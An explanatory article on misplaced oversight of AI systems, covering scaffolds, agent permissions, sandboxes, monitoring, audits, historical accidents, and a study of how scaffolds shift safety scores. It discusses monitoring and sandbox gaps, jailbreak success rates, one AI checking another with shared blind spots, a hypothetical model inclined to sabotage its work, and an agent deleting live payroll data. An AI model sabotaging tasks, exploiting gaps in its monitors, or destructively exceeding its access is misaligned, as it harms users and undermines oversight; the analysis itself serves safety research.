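# Oversight applied to the wrong parts of AI systems

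## The parts of a deployed AI system and where oversight is usually applied

Oversight of an AI system is the work of finding out whether the system could cause harm, and of preventing, detecting or stopping that harm. Developers do most of this work, with some done by customers, outside auditors, government institutes and regulators. A system consists of the trained network at its centre, the software that calls the network, the accounts and data which that software can reach, and the people who rely on the results. Harm can come through any of these parts, but most published safety tests concern the network. Oversight is misplaced when people put serious effort into one part of a system but largely fail to watch a foreseeable route to harm through another.

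### One request through a coding agent

A hypothetical payroll software company has given its engineers a coding agent, and one engineer asks it to fix the incorrect rounding of overtime pay in the March report. The steps that follow are those that *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, the coding agent made by Bolin's employer, OpenAI.

The engineer's sentence first goes to the scaffold (also called a harness), the program that calls the model and carries out the model's actions. The scaffold gathers material for the prompt, a much longer text. In the Codex prompt, the engineer's words come after a system message from OpenAI's servers, a list of tools, general instructions, a description of the agent's file and network access, any standing instructions from the company or the engineer, and the name of the current folder.

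All of this goes to the model, the trained network that turns an input into an output. Its weights store what it learned in training. They are a very large set of numbers that anyone with access can copy as a file, though in this example they stay on the provider's servers. The model's output is either a final reply or a tool call, which is a request for the scaffold to do something, such as list the files in a folder. After a tool call, the scaffold runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again. According to Bolin, this loop can go through hundreds of tool calls before the model gives a final reply. A model that takes actions over many steps in a scaffold like this is called an agent.

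The engineer reads the agent's closing message ("I corrected the rounding"), but as Bolin points out, a coding agent's main output is often the code it has written or changed on the machine. The agent's permissions determine which accounts, data, networks and actions are available to it. If it runs under the engineer's account, and that account can write to the live payroll database, the agent can too.

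A sandbox is an isolated computer environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. It can cover less than people expect. The Codex sandbox, for example, applies only to the command-line tool that comes with Codex. Other tools, such as those a customer connects through the Model Context Protocol (a common standard for plugging tools into agents), have to enforce their own limits. So if the payroll company has connected its customer-support tickets this way, the agent's edits to those tickets happen outside the sandbox.

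The provider also runs production safeguards alongside the model: instructions, classifiers that screen inputs and replies, and monitors. The deployment context is who uses the system, for what, in which product and with what human checks. Here the check might be a second engineer who reads every change before it reaches customers, or there might be none. The last part is aggregate use, which is all of the system's replies and actions taken together. If 200 engineers each send 30 requests a day, the system receives 6,000 requests, and a mistake that occurs in one request per thousand happens six times a day without any one engineer seeing a pattern.

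### What each kind of oversight covers

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, divides safety evaluations into those that assess a model's outputs alone and those that assess what happens when people or other systems use them. Capability tests, in which evaluators give the model tasks and score the results, belong to the first group. A capability test with a fixed, standard set of tasks is called a benchmark, and evaluators can use it to compare models. For the payroll company, such a test shows how well the model writes code, or whether it can write an attack program, but it does not cover the engineer's database account.

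In red-teaming, people or automated systems act as adversaries and search for failures. This can cover more of the system, since a red team can test the finished product with its safeguards and tools in place, but the actual coverage depends on the assignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that results vary with factors such as the team's composition, its instructions and the model's access to tools, and warns that finding no risk does not mean the risk is low. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises current practice for stopping as soon as harmful content appears, without testing whether a user could have done anything with it. Uplift studies address that gap by including users in the evaluation and comparing people who have the model with people who don't.

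Output filters are production safeguards that check replies before they reach the user. A filter on the provider's servers can screen the text of a command, but it can't account for what the payroll company's accounts can reach unless somebody supplies that information. Monitoring continues while the system is in use. It is the oversight best suited to long sequences of actions and to aggregate use, provided that someone keeps the records and reviews them together. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents from public documents and correspondence with developers. They found detailed records of actions in only 10, while 12 offered customers either no usage monitoring or only a notice when they reached a usage limit.

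Weight security protects a model's weights against theft and tampering. It matters because a thief can run stolen weights without the provider's production safeguards. It does not affect what a customer's agent does with a payroll database.

An audit is a formal review that can in principle cover every part described so far, along with the organisation that runs them, but in practice audits are narrower. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed outside assessments of leading developers as of December 2025. Most assessors had only the access of an ordinary user. They concentrated on technical systems, "often just models", and comparatively few looked at mitigations or at controls on the wider platform. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still described auditing as an immature field.

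### Why the model gets most of the attention

Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations published between 2018 and 2023 and found that most dealt with a model's outputs in isolation. An earlier tally by Google DeepMind (2023), where Rauh and colleagues also worked, found that 85.6% of evaluations concerned capability, 9.1% people's interaction with a system and 5.3% its effects on society. These figures count published evaluations, so they treat a quick benchmark the same as a year-long field study and include little ordinary security work on accounts and networks. The figures are also old, but newer evidence on agents is consistent with them. Of the 30 agents in the index, Staufer and colleagues found only four with a system card (the document in which a developer reports how it built and tested a system)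 specific to the agent. They found no published internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about outside testing for 23, though developers may have done work they did not publish.

One cause is that models are easy to measure and compare. Rauh and colleagues observe that AI practitioners know and favour automated benchmarks, that anyone can test a model through a public interface, and that many evaluations appear as part of a product launch, where capability is the main subject. Singapore's AI safety institute writes in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (Singapore AISI, 2026) that results from tests of whole systems depend so much on context that they are hard to compare across deployments. Tests that involve people are even harder to compare. CSET cites a study of biological attack planning in which differences in the participants' expertise affected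 their success more than access to a model did.

Control also affects where oversight is applied. A provider can test its own model without asking anyone, but the rest of the system usually belongs to several parties. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that each party typically sees and controls only the components it manages, and that auditors tend to examine either the model or the finished application and overlook the components between them. The payroll company cannot inspect the model, and the provider cannot see the company's database accounts. Staufer and colleagues describe this situation in HubSpot's agent builder, where the platform cannot anticipate every use and the business customer cannot inspect the model.

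A model is also easy to identify in a rule or a document. It has a version number and a release date, so a legislator can attach duties to it and a developer can write a model card about it. Apollo Research (2024), a safety lab, quotes Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, which classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with tools that include benchmarks. Laws can cover more than the model (the same Act requires impact assessments for high-risk systems), but the permissions that customers grant to their agents are much harder to define in a statute.

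There is still a reasonable case for starting with the model, so heavy attention to it is not by itself evidence of error. Nearly all the agents in the index run on one of three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini, so a flaw in one model can affect many products, and a few evaluators can examine something that thousands of companies use. Test results are also informative. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) defends safety evaluations against critics who think them nearly worthless, and proposes asking which claims a given evaluation establishes. A low rate of harmful replies, for example, establishes something about the model under the conditions of that test. Whether safety can be a property of a model at all is disputed. AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property* rejects the idea, and *AI safety is sometimes a model property* defends a limited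 version.

### Three tests for misplaced oversight

The closest established idea is what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error: an auditor examines one component correctly, then wrongly treats the finding as a verdict on the whole. They think this happens easily because it is easy to audit "what is most legible rather than what is most risk-relevant". One of their examples is an audit that clears a company's flagship product while an internal tool with broader permissions goes unexamined. An abstraction error is a mistake in reasoning, and an auditor can make one without anything bad happening afterwards. Misplaced oversight, as a label for cases, needs an event. A case qualifies if it passes three tests:

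1. Someone put substantial effort into overseeing one part of the system.
2. Harm, or a near miss, came through a different part.
3. People could have foreseen that pathway at the time, with the information they had or could easily have got.

Suppose the payroll agent overwrites a table of live salary data while checking its rounding fix. The provider had spent months testing and red-teaming the model, and the payroll company chose the product based on the results, but nobody had checked what the engineer's account could write to. This counts as oversight applied to the wrong part of the system because the effort was substantial, the harm came through permissions, and the harm was foreseeable. Anyone could have seen the access in the account settings, and AI systems were already known to delete important files by accident.

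If the company had reviewed the account before the rollout, but the reviewer had spent only ten minutes on it and missed the write access, that would be weak oversight of the right part. The remedy would be a better review, not shifting effort away from the model. If instead the account had no write access to live data, and an unknown defect in the database software had sent test entries to the live table anyway, the event would be an accident. It would fail the third test because nobody could reasonably have planned for the defect.

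The tests do not determine who is to blame. In the first version, the provider may have done everything its position allowed, and each organisation could assume that the other was overseeing the part that went unchecked. "Substantial" also has no fixed threshold, but a developer that ran only one benchmark has too little oversight, which is a different problem from applying oversight to the wrong parts.

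### What a collection of failures can show

Collections of misplaced oversight cases, including the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, start with things that went wrong. They can show that a pathway to harm exists and how the harm occurred, but they cannot give a failure rate because they omit deployments that had the same gap and caused no harm. For instance, Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for 8 of their 30 agents. This 27% is not a failure rate, because it depends on what researchers looked for and what companies disclosed, and it does not account for how many tasks each agent carried out.

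The selection of cases also biases the comparison between parts of the system. When training or a filter stops a dangerous reply, there is usually no incident to report, so a set of cases drawn from failures in other parts mostly leaves out the successes of oversight at the model. Companies that disclose their mistakes will supply more of the cases than companies that don't, so the number of cases from each company is weak evidence of whose oversight was worse.

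Hindsight affects the third test most. Once the salary table is gone, the path to it looks obvious, but beforehand it was one of many things that might go wrong, and nobody can guard against them all equally. The best protection is evidence that predates the harm, such as an earlier incident of the same type or a warning in a supplier's documentation. Bolin's statement that the Codex sandbox leaves out tools from other sources appeared in January 2026, so a customer harmed through such a tool later that year could hardly call the pathway unforeseeable. A threat model, which states what harm people fear, who or what could cause it and by which steps, would be better evidence still, but Brundage and colleagues report that neither companies nor evaluators typically publish substantive ones. Without a record of this kind, a judgment that the harm was foreseeable should count for less, because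 the people making it already know what happened.

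## Why sound parts can make an unsafe system

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson distinguishes reliability from safety, which people easily confuse. A part is reliable if it meets its specification, and a system is safe if it does no harm as a whole. Neither property guarantees the other. A coding agent that crashes at every request is unreliable, but it won't delete anybody's salary records. Conversely, a system can do damage even when every part is reliable, and an inspector who checks the parts one at a time will then pass them all.

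The payroll company could have an accident like that. Suppose the personnel department labels new employees on probation "trial", and an engineer who thinks the label marks leftover test entries asks the agent to delete every row with that label from the staff table. The model writes a correct command. The scaffold runs it as written, and the database executes it because the account has the right to delete rows. At midnight the backup program overwrites the previous day's copy with the current table, as it does every night. Now 40 employees are missing from both the table and its backup. A more reliable database would still have deleted them. An account that cannot delete staff, or a backup program that keeps older copies, would have helped.

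*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) dates safety engineering to around 1950, when engineers dealt with failures such as a structure giving way and assumed that equipment working as intended was safe. Autonomous machines made that assumption hard to keep. Car engineers in particular now also assess the "safety of the intended function", or whether a system could hurt someone while doing exactly what its designers meant it to do.

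### The Therac-25 radiation machine

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries.

The machine's turntable rotated different equipment into the beam for electron and X-ray treatment. In a third position there was no beam, only a light for positioning the patient. X-ray treatment needed a far stronger beam because the X-ray equipment weakened it before it reached the patient. A beam that strong could kill the patient if the turntable was in the wrong position. Three small switches signaled the turntable's position to the computer, according to *Turntable Positioning*, a sidebar to the article.

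After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL could not reproduce the malfunction but suspected a switch. Its engineers found that one bad signal could mislead the computer about the turntable's position. They changed the design so that the computer could work out the position even with one switch broken, and they added a software check on the turntable's movement. Although it had never established that a switch caused the accident, AECL then told hospitals that the hazard had fallen by a factor of at least 100,000, and four more overdoses followed.

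Investigators later found two software faults, and better switches could not have prevented the harm from either. One came to light after two overdoses in Tyler, Texas, in 1986. If an operator chose X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry to electrons, one part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position while another kept the beam settings for X-rays. The patient would get an overdose even if the switches reported the position perfectly, because the program never compared the position with the beam settings. The other fault caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. A counter in the program returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the program skipped checking the turntable whenever the counter was zero. AECL's early fix had removed a real weakness in the hardware but left both software faults in place.

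The Tyler fault also existed in the software of an older AECL machine, the Therac-20, but there it blew fuses instead of injuring patients because the machine had independent protective circuits. AECL left much of that hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. In February 1987 it announced corrections, including a circuit that stops the beam after a single pulse if it detects an unsafe level of radiation. Leveson and Turner call this an independent safety mechanism against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors, and it does not depend on anyone having found the error first.

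The Therac-25 shows that the danger of a fault depends on what surrounds it, since the same fault was a nuisance in another machine and lethal in this one. It is weaker evidence that reliable parts can do harm, because its software had plain programming errors. The case also fits the definition of misplaced oversight fairly well. AECL put real engineering effort into the switches, and it could have foreseen trouble in the software because its own 1983 safety analysis had explicitly excluded any remaining programming errors.

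### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a small leak at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania led to severe damage to the reactor core. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission) found that a relief valve in the cooling system opened when pressure rose, as it should, but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The indicator light in the control room showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators had learned to keep the water in one tank at a set level and feared overfilling the system, so they cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. If they had left the pumps alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

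The valve was broken, but the pumps worked, the light worked as designed, and the operators did what they had learned to do. Other investigations called operator error the fundamental cause. The Kemeny Commission agreed that the operators' actions had turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but it traced those actions to poor training, confusing procedures and a control room that was "seriously deficient under accident conditions".

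Before the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, had focused mostly on large breaks, in which a big pipe ruptures and the reactor loses its cooling water quickly. The Kemeny Commission found that the NRC had paid too little attention to small leaks. Operators have little time to act after a large break, and the Kemeny Commission suggested that this may be why designers neglected what operators would need in a slower accident. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, operators could not suppress the unimportant ones, and some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. Hydrogen also took the plant's managers by surprise. During licensing, the utility and the NRC had agreed that a significant amount would take weeks to build up in the containment building after a large break. The small leak produced enough for a burn or explosion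 in the first ten hours.

The Three Mile Island accident followed specific warnings. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, and operators there also interfered with the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9% power and suffered no serious harm. Thirteen months before the accident, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied both reactors, wrote that a repeat under other conditions could be very serious. He urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but it sent no new ones. An NRC official and an engineer at another utility raised similar concerns, and nobody passed those on to the plants either.

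The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) should have drawn attention to small leaks too. Its team of about 60 people spent three years tracing thousands of possible accident sequences and estimating their likelihood. According to the Kemeny Commission, the study had shown that leaks of roughly this size were much more likely than the large breaks reactors had to be designed for, and could have the same consequences. By the time of the accident, American plants had run for more than 400 reactor-years, long enough on the study's figures that people should have expected an accident like this one. Yet the NRC had not systematically used the study when it reviewed designs.

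This may be partly because the study was easy to read as reassuring. Its summary put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. That is only 2% over 400 reactor-years, so the Kemeny Commission was presumably thinking of a wider class of accidents than full core melts. The summary also estimated that the most likely core melt would cause less than $1 million in property damage, but this excluded damage to the plant itself and the cost of replacing its electricity. Those two items made up most of the cost of Three Mile Island, which the Kemeny Commission estimated at between $1 billion and $1.86 billion if the plant could be repaired. According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission history of the period, outside reviewers praised the study's methods but attacked some of its calculations and the "soothing tones" of its summary. The agency then told its staff to be cautious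 with such techniques, two months before the accident.

Three Mile Island is a stronger case of misplaced oversight than the Therac-25, because the warnings were in writing and described the right sequence of events. The work on severe accidents was not wasted, since the plant's systems and buildings held back almost all of the radioactive iodine that escaped from the fuel. But the NRC mistakenly treated large breaks as if they covered the smaller ones.

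### The dispute over whether safety belongs to the model

In March 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar argument about AI. They hold that, with a few exceptions, it makes no sense to ask whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main premise is that a model often lacks the information needed to identify misuse, and the person making the request decides what information it gets. Disinformation is one of their examples. Even if a developer could train a model never to write anything false, a propagandist could ask it for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. They cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading material on social media had 50 times the effect of false material. A model that screens requests by their likely intent will help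 some malicious users and refuse many innocent ones.

They make four recommendations. Defences against misuse should sit mainly outside the model, where attackers use its outputs. Decisions about releasing a model should rest on its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing models and other technology. Red teams should give early warning of what attackers are becoming able to do, rather than ask whether anyone can misuse a model, since the answer is always yes. Outside parties should lead this work, because a developer that builds the strongest possible attack may learn that its product is useful to attackers and that it can't prevent this, which it is better off not knowing.

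The argument has limits, which its authors acknowledge. It applies less strongly to accidents, bias and other problems that don't involve misuse, and they do not claim that red-teaming or training models to refuse requests is useless. They also accept that some content, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They first included intimate images made without consent, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person shown has consented. They still think it worthwhile for developers to block all nude images, because the loss to legitimate users is tolerable. This concession is important because it means that a model can sometimes prevent misuse without information about the context, provided that refusing everyone does little harm to legitimate users.

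The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied that May in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*. O'Keefe (2024) agrees with many of their points but rejects the general claim. He argues that it sometimes makes sense to improve safety by changing the model, and at other times by changing the surrounding system or the context of use. He says that finding the best place to intervene takes skill and careful thought, and that blanket statements excluding either option are unhelpful.

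The two sides are partly answering different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly ask whether someone can establish that a model is safe by examining it alone. O'Keefe asks whether changing the model can make harm less likely. Changing a model can reduce the chance of harm even if examining it alone can't establish that it is safe, just as better brakes make a car safer even though nobody can certify the car by inspecting its brakes. The best place to act varies from case to case, and the two sides still disagree about how often it is the model.

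### Three test cases

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is a phishing email, which might say that a project deadline is close and ask the reader to open a link. Plenty of honest emails do the same, and the harm lies in the linked page, which the model hasn't had access to. To refuse all such messages, a model would have to refuse to write ordinary email, which would be far too restrictive. Email scanners and lists of known malicious addresses do better because they can examine the link, and they work just as well on messages written by people. O'Keefe's position leads to the same conclusion. The case changes somewhat if an agent handles the whole operation, from choosing the victim to building the fake page, because the model then has much more information about the operation.

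**Dangerous biological knowledge in openly released weights.** Narayanan and Kapoor argue that information about biological weapons is already on the internet, and that the hard parts are practical, such as obtaining materials and culturing cells safely. They also argue that most questions an attacker would ask concern biology in general, so a model that was sure never to help would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. Both points are good reasons to control materials and laboratories. But the point about available information is an empirical claim from early 2024 that models added little, and it needs retesting as models improve.

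Open release also removes some of the alternatives to changing the model itself. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that a company running a closed model can review an account's history of perhaps hundreds of requests and find misuse that no single request would reveal. Once anyone can download the weights, the developer can no longer do this or suspend the account. It can control only whether to release the model and what the model knows and does at the moment of release. O'Keefe's position is therefore stronger for open models, though how much stronger depends on how much the knowledge would add to what an attacker could find elsewhere and how much legitimate research would suffer if the developer left it out.

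A model might try to sabotage whatever work people give it, whether in a hospital or a payroll office. The argument from missing context doesn't apply here, because the harmful intention comes from the model and not from a user who is hiding something. Legitimate users would lose nothing if the developer removed the tendency, and since many products share one model, a single correction would protect them all. This example supports O'Keefe most clearly, and it lies outside the main scope of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. The amount of harm would still depend on the rest of the system. The same model could do less damage if it could only draft text for a careful reader than if it could write to a live database. Such limits matter even more if the developer's tests might miss the tendency.

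### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid and colleagues describe the same divide as one between two professions. Upstream safety is their term for the work AI developers do on a general-purpose model before anyone has settled on a particular use. Developers ask what the model can do, test it, and then improve it or add safeguards. Downstream safety is the older engineering practice of starting from a particular use and asking what could hurt someone. Engineers trace the causes of each hazard and design the system so that no single failure produces it. They often write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

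The safeguards a humanoid robot needs depend on how it is used. In a care home it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so its designers need to limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people most at risk are likely to be maintenance workers, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they come near. Its owner could not learn which of these safeguards to install by testing the robot on its own, however thoroughly.

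Car makers have tried to assess parts without specifying how they would be used, and one of the three engineers advised on such a case, an electric motor. The analysts had to consider every possible arrangement, such as one motor on the rear axle or one at each wheel, which turned out to be harder than analysing one actual car. A general-purpose language model has vastly more possible uses than a motor, so a developer who wants to declare it safe in advance faces the same difficulty on a far larger scale.

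Downstream engineers may aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million hours of operation. In published tests of language models, attempts to get past the safety training have succeeded at rates in the tens of percent. McDermid and colleagues say this seems very far from acceptable, but that it depends on the use, which the developers' frameworks mostly leave out. If 20% of such attempts succeed, that matters far more when the model sets drug doses without a human check than when it can only write jokes for a greeting card.

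Two safeguards give much less security than they appear to if the same cause can defeat both. Engineers call this a common cause failure, and it could easily happen when one AI model checks another. If developers trained both models on the same data, or adapted both from the same underlying model, the checker may share the other's blind spots. An inspector who approved each model separately could miss this.

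Downstream methods can't replace model testing as they stand. Engineers need to see how a system works to trace its failures, but even developers have only a limited understanding of what happens inside a large model. Much of the analysis is also done by hand, which McDermid and colleagues consider unworkable given the number of AI applications and the speed of change. They propose that developers turn their test results into descriptions of how a model tends to fail, which engineers could then apply to particular uses. If a model tends to fail in unfamiliar conditions, for instance, the engineers of a self-driving car would ask whether road signs differ between France and Germany. This is a research proposal, and they report no trial of it.

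They suggest a similar division of work for regulators. A maritime agency can assess an AI system that plans ships' voyages, but it has neither the legal powers nor the staff to examine risks beyond shipping. National AI regulators would advise such agencies and handle dangers that cross sectors, such as a fault that disrupts the booking systems for every form of transport at once.

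## Instructions and software around the model

Besides gathering the prompt and carrying out the model's actions, a scaffold may rewrite the user's request, divide it into parts, or feed the model's output into another call to the model. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) counts the prompts, tools and control logic as parts of a scaffold. A company can change any of them without changing the weights, so a test result from one scaffold may not hold under another.

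### The same question under four scaffolds

Suppose someone tests a system for social bias with this question: "Robert and Margaret both phoned the help desk. Who is bad with computers?" The options are (A) Robert, (B) not answerable and (C) Margaret. The right answer is B, because the question gives no evidence about either of them.

In a direct call, the software sends the model a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message) and then the question with its three options. The model's first reply is the final answer.

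A reason-and-act (ReAct) loop adds an instruction to write down a thought and then choose an action, such as searching the text or using a calculator. The scaffold repeats this, as Codex does. The full question stays in the prompt every round, and only the last answer counts.

Some scaffolds use several agents, including a critic. The scaffold sends the first agent's draft answer to the critic, often the same model with different instructions, which checks it for errors and bias. The first agent can then revise the answer. The critic can catch mistakes, but its feedback can also lead the first agent to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

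The fourth kind of scaffold, which programmers call map-reduce, splits the task. One call breaks the question into smaller ones, perhaps "What do we know about each caller?" and "Who is bad with computers?" Separate worker calls each answer one of these without access to the original question. A final call receives the original question and the workers' answers, then merges the answers. The second worker's prompt omits the "not answerable" option, so that worker may well name Margaret, and the final call may then adopt that answer.

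### How much the scaffold changed safety scores

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, compared these four arrangements on six models as they stood in February 2026: Anthropic's Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. The questions came from four safety benchmarks:

- BBQ tests for social bias (800 questions).
- TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions (817).
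- XSTest and OR-Bench, which Gringras combined, test whether a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones that merely look dangerous (500).
- A set written by an earlier Claude model tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user holds (500).

Six models answered each of these 2,617 questions in four arrangements, producing 62,808 records. Gringras excluded 2,696, mostly because the wrong version of Gemini had answered the sycophancy questions, and analysed the remaining 60,112. Before collecting the data, he publicly registered his hypotheses and his rule for treating a scaffold as equivalent to direct use, which was that their results had to be within two percentage points of each other.

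Share of safe answers in Gringras's study:

| Arrangement | All four benchmarks | TruthfulQA | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call | 75.9% | 83.5% | 33.8% |
| Reason-and-act loop | 75.1% | 84.4% | 34.1% |
| Agent with critic | 75.0% | 87.6% | 36.0% |
| Task splitting | 68.6% | 64.2% | 34.2% |

The loop and the critic each lowered the overall score by less than one point, which is within the margin. Task splitting lowered it by 7.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.4 to 8.1.

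Gringras also expresses this fall as a "number needed to harm", a medical measure of how many patients must receive a treatment for one more to suffer harm than would have otherwise. It equals one divided by the difference in risk, which here is 1 / 0.073, or about 14. On average, sending 14 questions through the task-splitting scaffold instead of directly to the model produces one additional unsafe answer.

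The figure of 14 depends on the mix of questions. On TruthfulQA alone, the score fell by 19.3 points, and the number needed to harm was 5. On XSTest and OR-Bench, the score rose by 8.4 points, partly because some models refused fewer harmless requests. However, Llama 4 also refused fewer of the dangerous ones (83.2% instead of 94.4%). "Unsafe" answers include wrong answers about popular misconceptions, so the figure of 14 doesn't measure how often people would get hurt.

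Averages across models can also hide large differences between them. On sycophancy, task splitting barely changed the average, at 34.2% against 33.8%. But on the same questions, the share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Opus 4.6 and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4. A company that used Opus and relied on the average would have missed the 16.8-point fall.

Gringras looked for a reason in the sub-questions. When they repeated the user's political leanings, values or opinions, 74.6% of the final answers were sycophantic, compared with 60.3% otherwise. Opus's sub-questions did this about twice as often as Llama 4's. He found the association after the fact, so it is worth testing further but doesn't establish the cause.

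### The missing answer options

To find out why task splitting did so badly, Gringras traced what each call received in 150 runs. In 75 of them, the text that went into the splitting step contained answer options. The options almost never reached the workers, appearing in none of the 150 prompts for the first worker, 3 of 148 for the second and 5 of 125 for the third. Words from the system prompt did reach every worker, so the missing text was part of the user's question.

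He then put the options back into the workers' prompts and ran 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA on five models. Opus had given 189 safe answers when called directly and 157 under task splitting. With the options restored, it gave 186, recovering 29 of the 32 lost answers (91%). DeepSeek recovered 66%, Mistral 63%, GPT-5.2 40% and Llama 4 none. The new prompts also told the workers to consider the options, which may account for some of the gain.

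A small test is consistent with this. On 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek's score fell 28 points with Gringras's own task-splitting scaffold, but only 4 with one built with LangChain, a common toolkit for agents. The workers in the LangChain scaffold could see the original question.

People do put conditions in their requests to an agent, even if most don't ask it multiple-choice questions. If an engineer at the payroll company writes "correct the overtime, but leave anyone on parental leave alone", and the scaffold passes a worker only "correct the overtime for these 50 employees", the worker cannot apply the exception. Gringras did not test cases like this. Checking them would take fairly little work, since a developer only has to record what each worker receives and compare it with the original request.

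### Why the scaffold is only part of the explanation

Gringras also calculated how much of the variation between safe and unsafe answers each factor explained. The type of scaffold explained 0.5% and the choice of benchmark 15.1%, about 33 times as much. This is less direct evidence that scaffolds hardly matter than it seems, because the benchmark's share includes differences in difficulty between benchmarks. These are large. With direct calls, models gave safe answers to 90.8% of the BBQ questions and 33.8% of the sycophancy questions. The scaffold's share is small because two of the three scaffolds changed little and the third raised some scores and lowered others. The effect could still be large in a single case, as with DeepSeek, whose TruthfulQA score differed by 47.5 points between its best and worst arrangement.

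The format of the question also had a large effect. In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five models 220 questions, each once with answer options and once without. Without options, the share of safe answers rose from 33.7% to 53.3% on sycophancy, from 79.3% to 85.0% on TruthfulQA and from 94.3% to 99.2% on BBQ. On MMLU, a general knowledge test that he used for comparison, scores fell from 85.4% to 76.2%. The least sycophantic model also changed, from GPT-5.2 with options to Opus 4.6 without them.

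Scores rose without answer options in the format experiment, but losing the options hurt scores badly under task splitting. In the format experiment, the model saw the whole question and could answer in its own words, whereas under task splitting a final call had to turn the workers' answers back into one of the original options. Some of the 5-to-20-point gap in the format experiment may also come from the judge, because another model graded the free answers while a program read off the chosen letter in the multiple-choice version.

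The wording of a scaffold's instructions can matter more than the scaffold's structure. Gringras built a chain of four calls and changed only the instructions. With neutral wording, BBQ accuracy stayed within four points of a direct call for all six models. With forceful instructions to look for bias, it fell for all six, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. Most of the drop came from questions where the passage contained the answer. The models replied "cannot be determined" to 31.6% of those, up from 9.4%. Similar instructions to check for misconceptions raised every model's score on TruthfulQA. A developer who adds a line about bias to a system prompt could therefore make the product less accurate, and would find out only by retesting it.

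The study has several limits:

- The scaffolds were simple versions. The reason-and-act loop had only a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the question's own text, and the model used a tool in about a quarter of the runs. The near-zero result for this loop may not carry over to an agent that browses the web or edits files.
- The benchmarks cover bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and refusals. They do not cover help with weapons, cyberattacks or deception of developers.
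- Three of the four benchmarks use multiple choice, which makes the loss of answer options unusually costly.
- Gringras built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested. Without Opus in the data, the fall under task splitting is 5.6 points.

Some of the numbers also changed between versions. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an earlier account of the same study, reported a 16.2-point effect of question format on BBQ, while the October 2026 version reports 4.8 points. Both versions report a 7.3-point fall under task splitting.

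### How scaffolds raise capability

Scaffolds also affect what a system can do. A model asked to multiply two long numbers may get the answer wrong if it has to reply at once, do better if it can work step by step, and make almost no mistakes with a calculator. These three systems use the same model but get different scores.

Developers usually try several prompts and scaffolds before they publish a capability score, and they report a good one. The published number is therefore roughly the score of the best system that the developer built on the model within the rules of the test. In symbols, for a model *m*:

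reported score(*m*) ≈ max score(*s*), over all systems *s* that the developer tried with *m*

For a dangerous capability, the published score is closer to a minimum than to a limit, because anyone who later builds a better scaffold can exceed it. A score from a bare model can be far too low. Scores for bias or sycophancy usually come from direct calls to the model, so a product built on it might score better or worse.

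In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues made an early attempt to measure such improvements on a common scale. For a model with an enhancement such as a tool or a scaffold, they estimated how many times as much computing power its developer would have needed in training to reach the same score without it. They called this multiple the "compute-equivalent gain". Most of the enhancements they reviewed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. One agent scaffold had a gain of more than 10 on a programming test, though it cost about 80 times as much to run. They worked from other researchers' published results and had little confidence in any single estimate. They suggested leaving room for improvements after release with a "safety buffer", in which protective measures take effect before a model reaches the level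 that developers consider dangerous.

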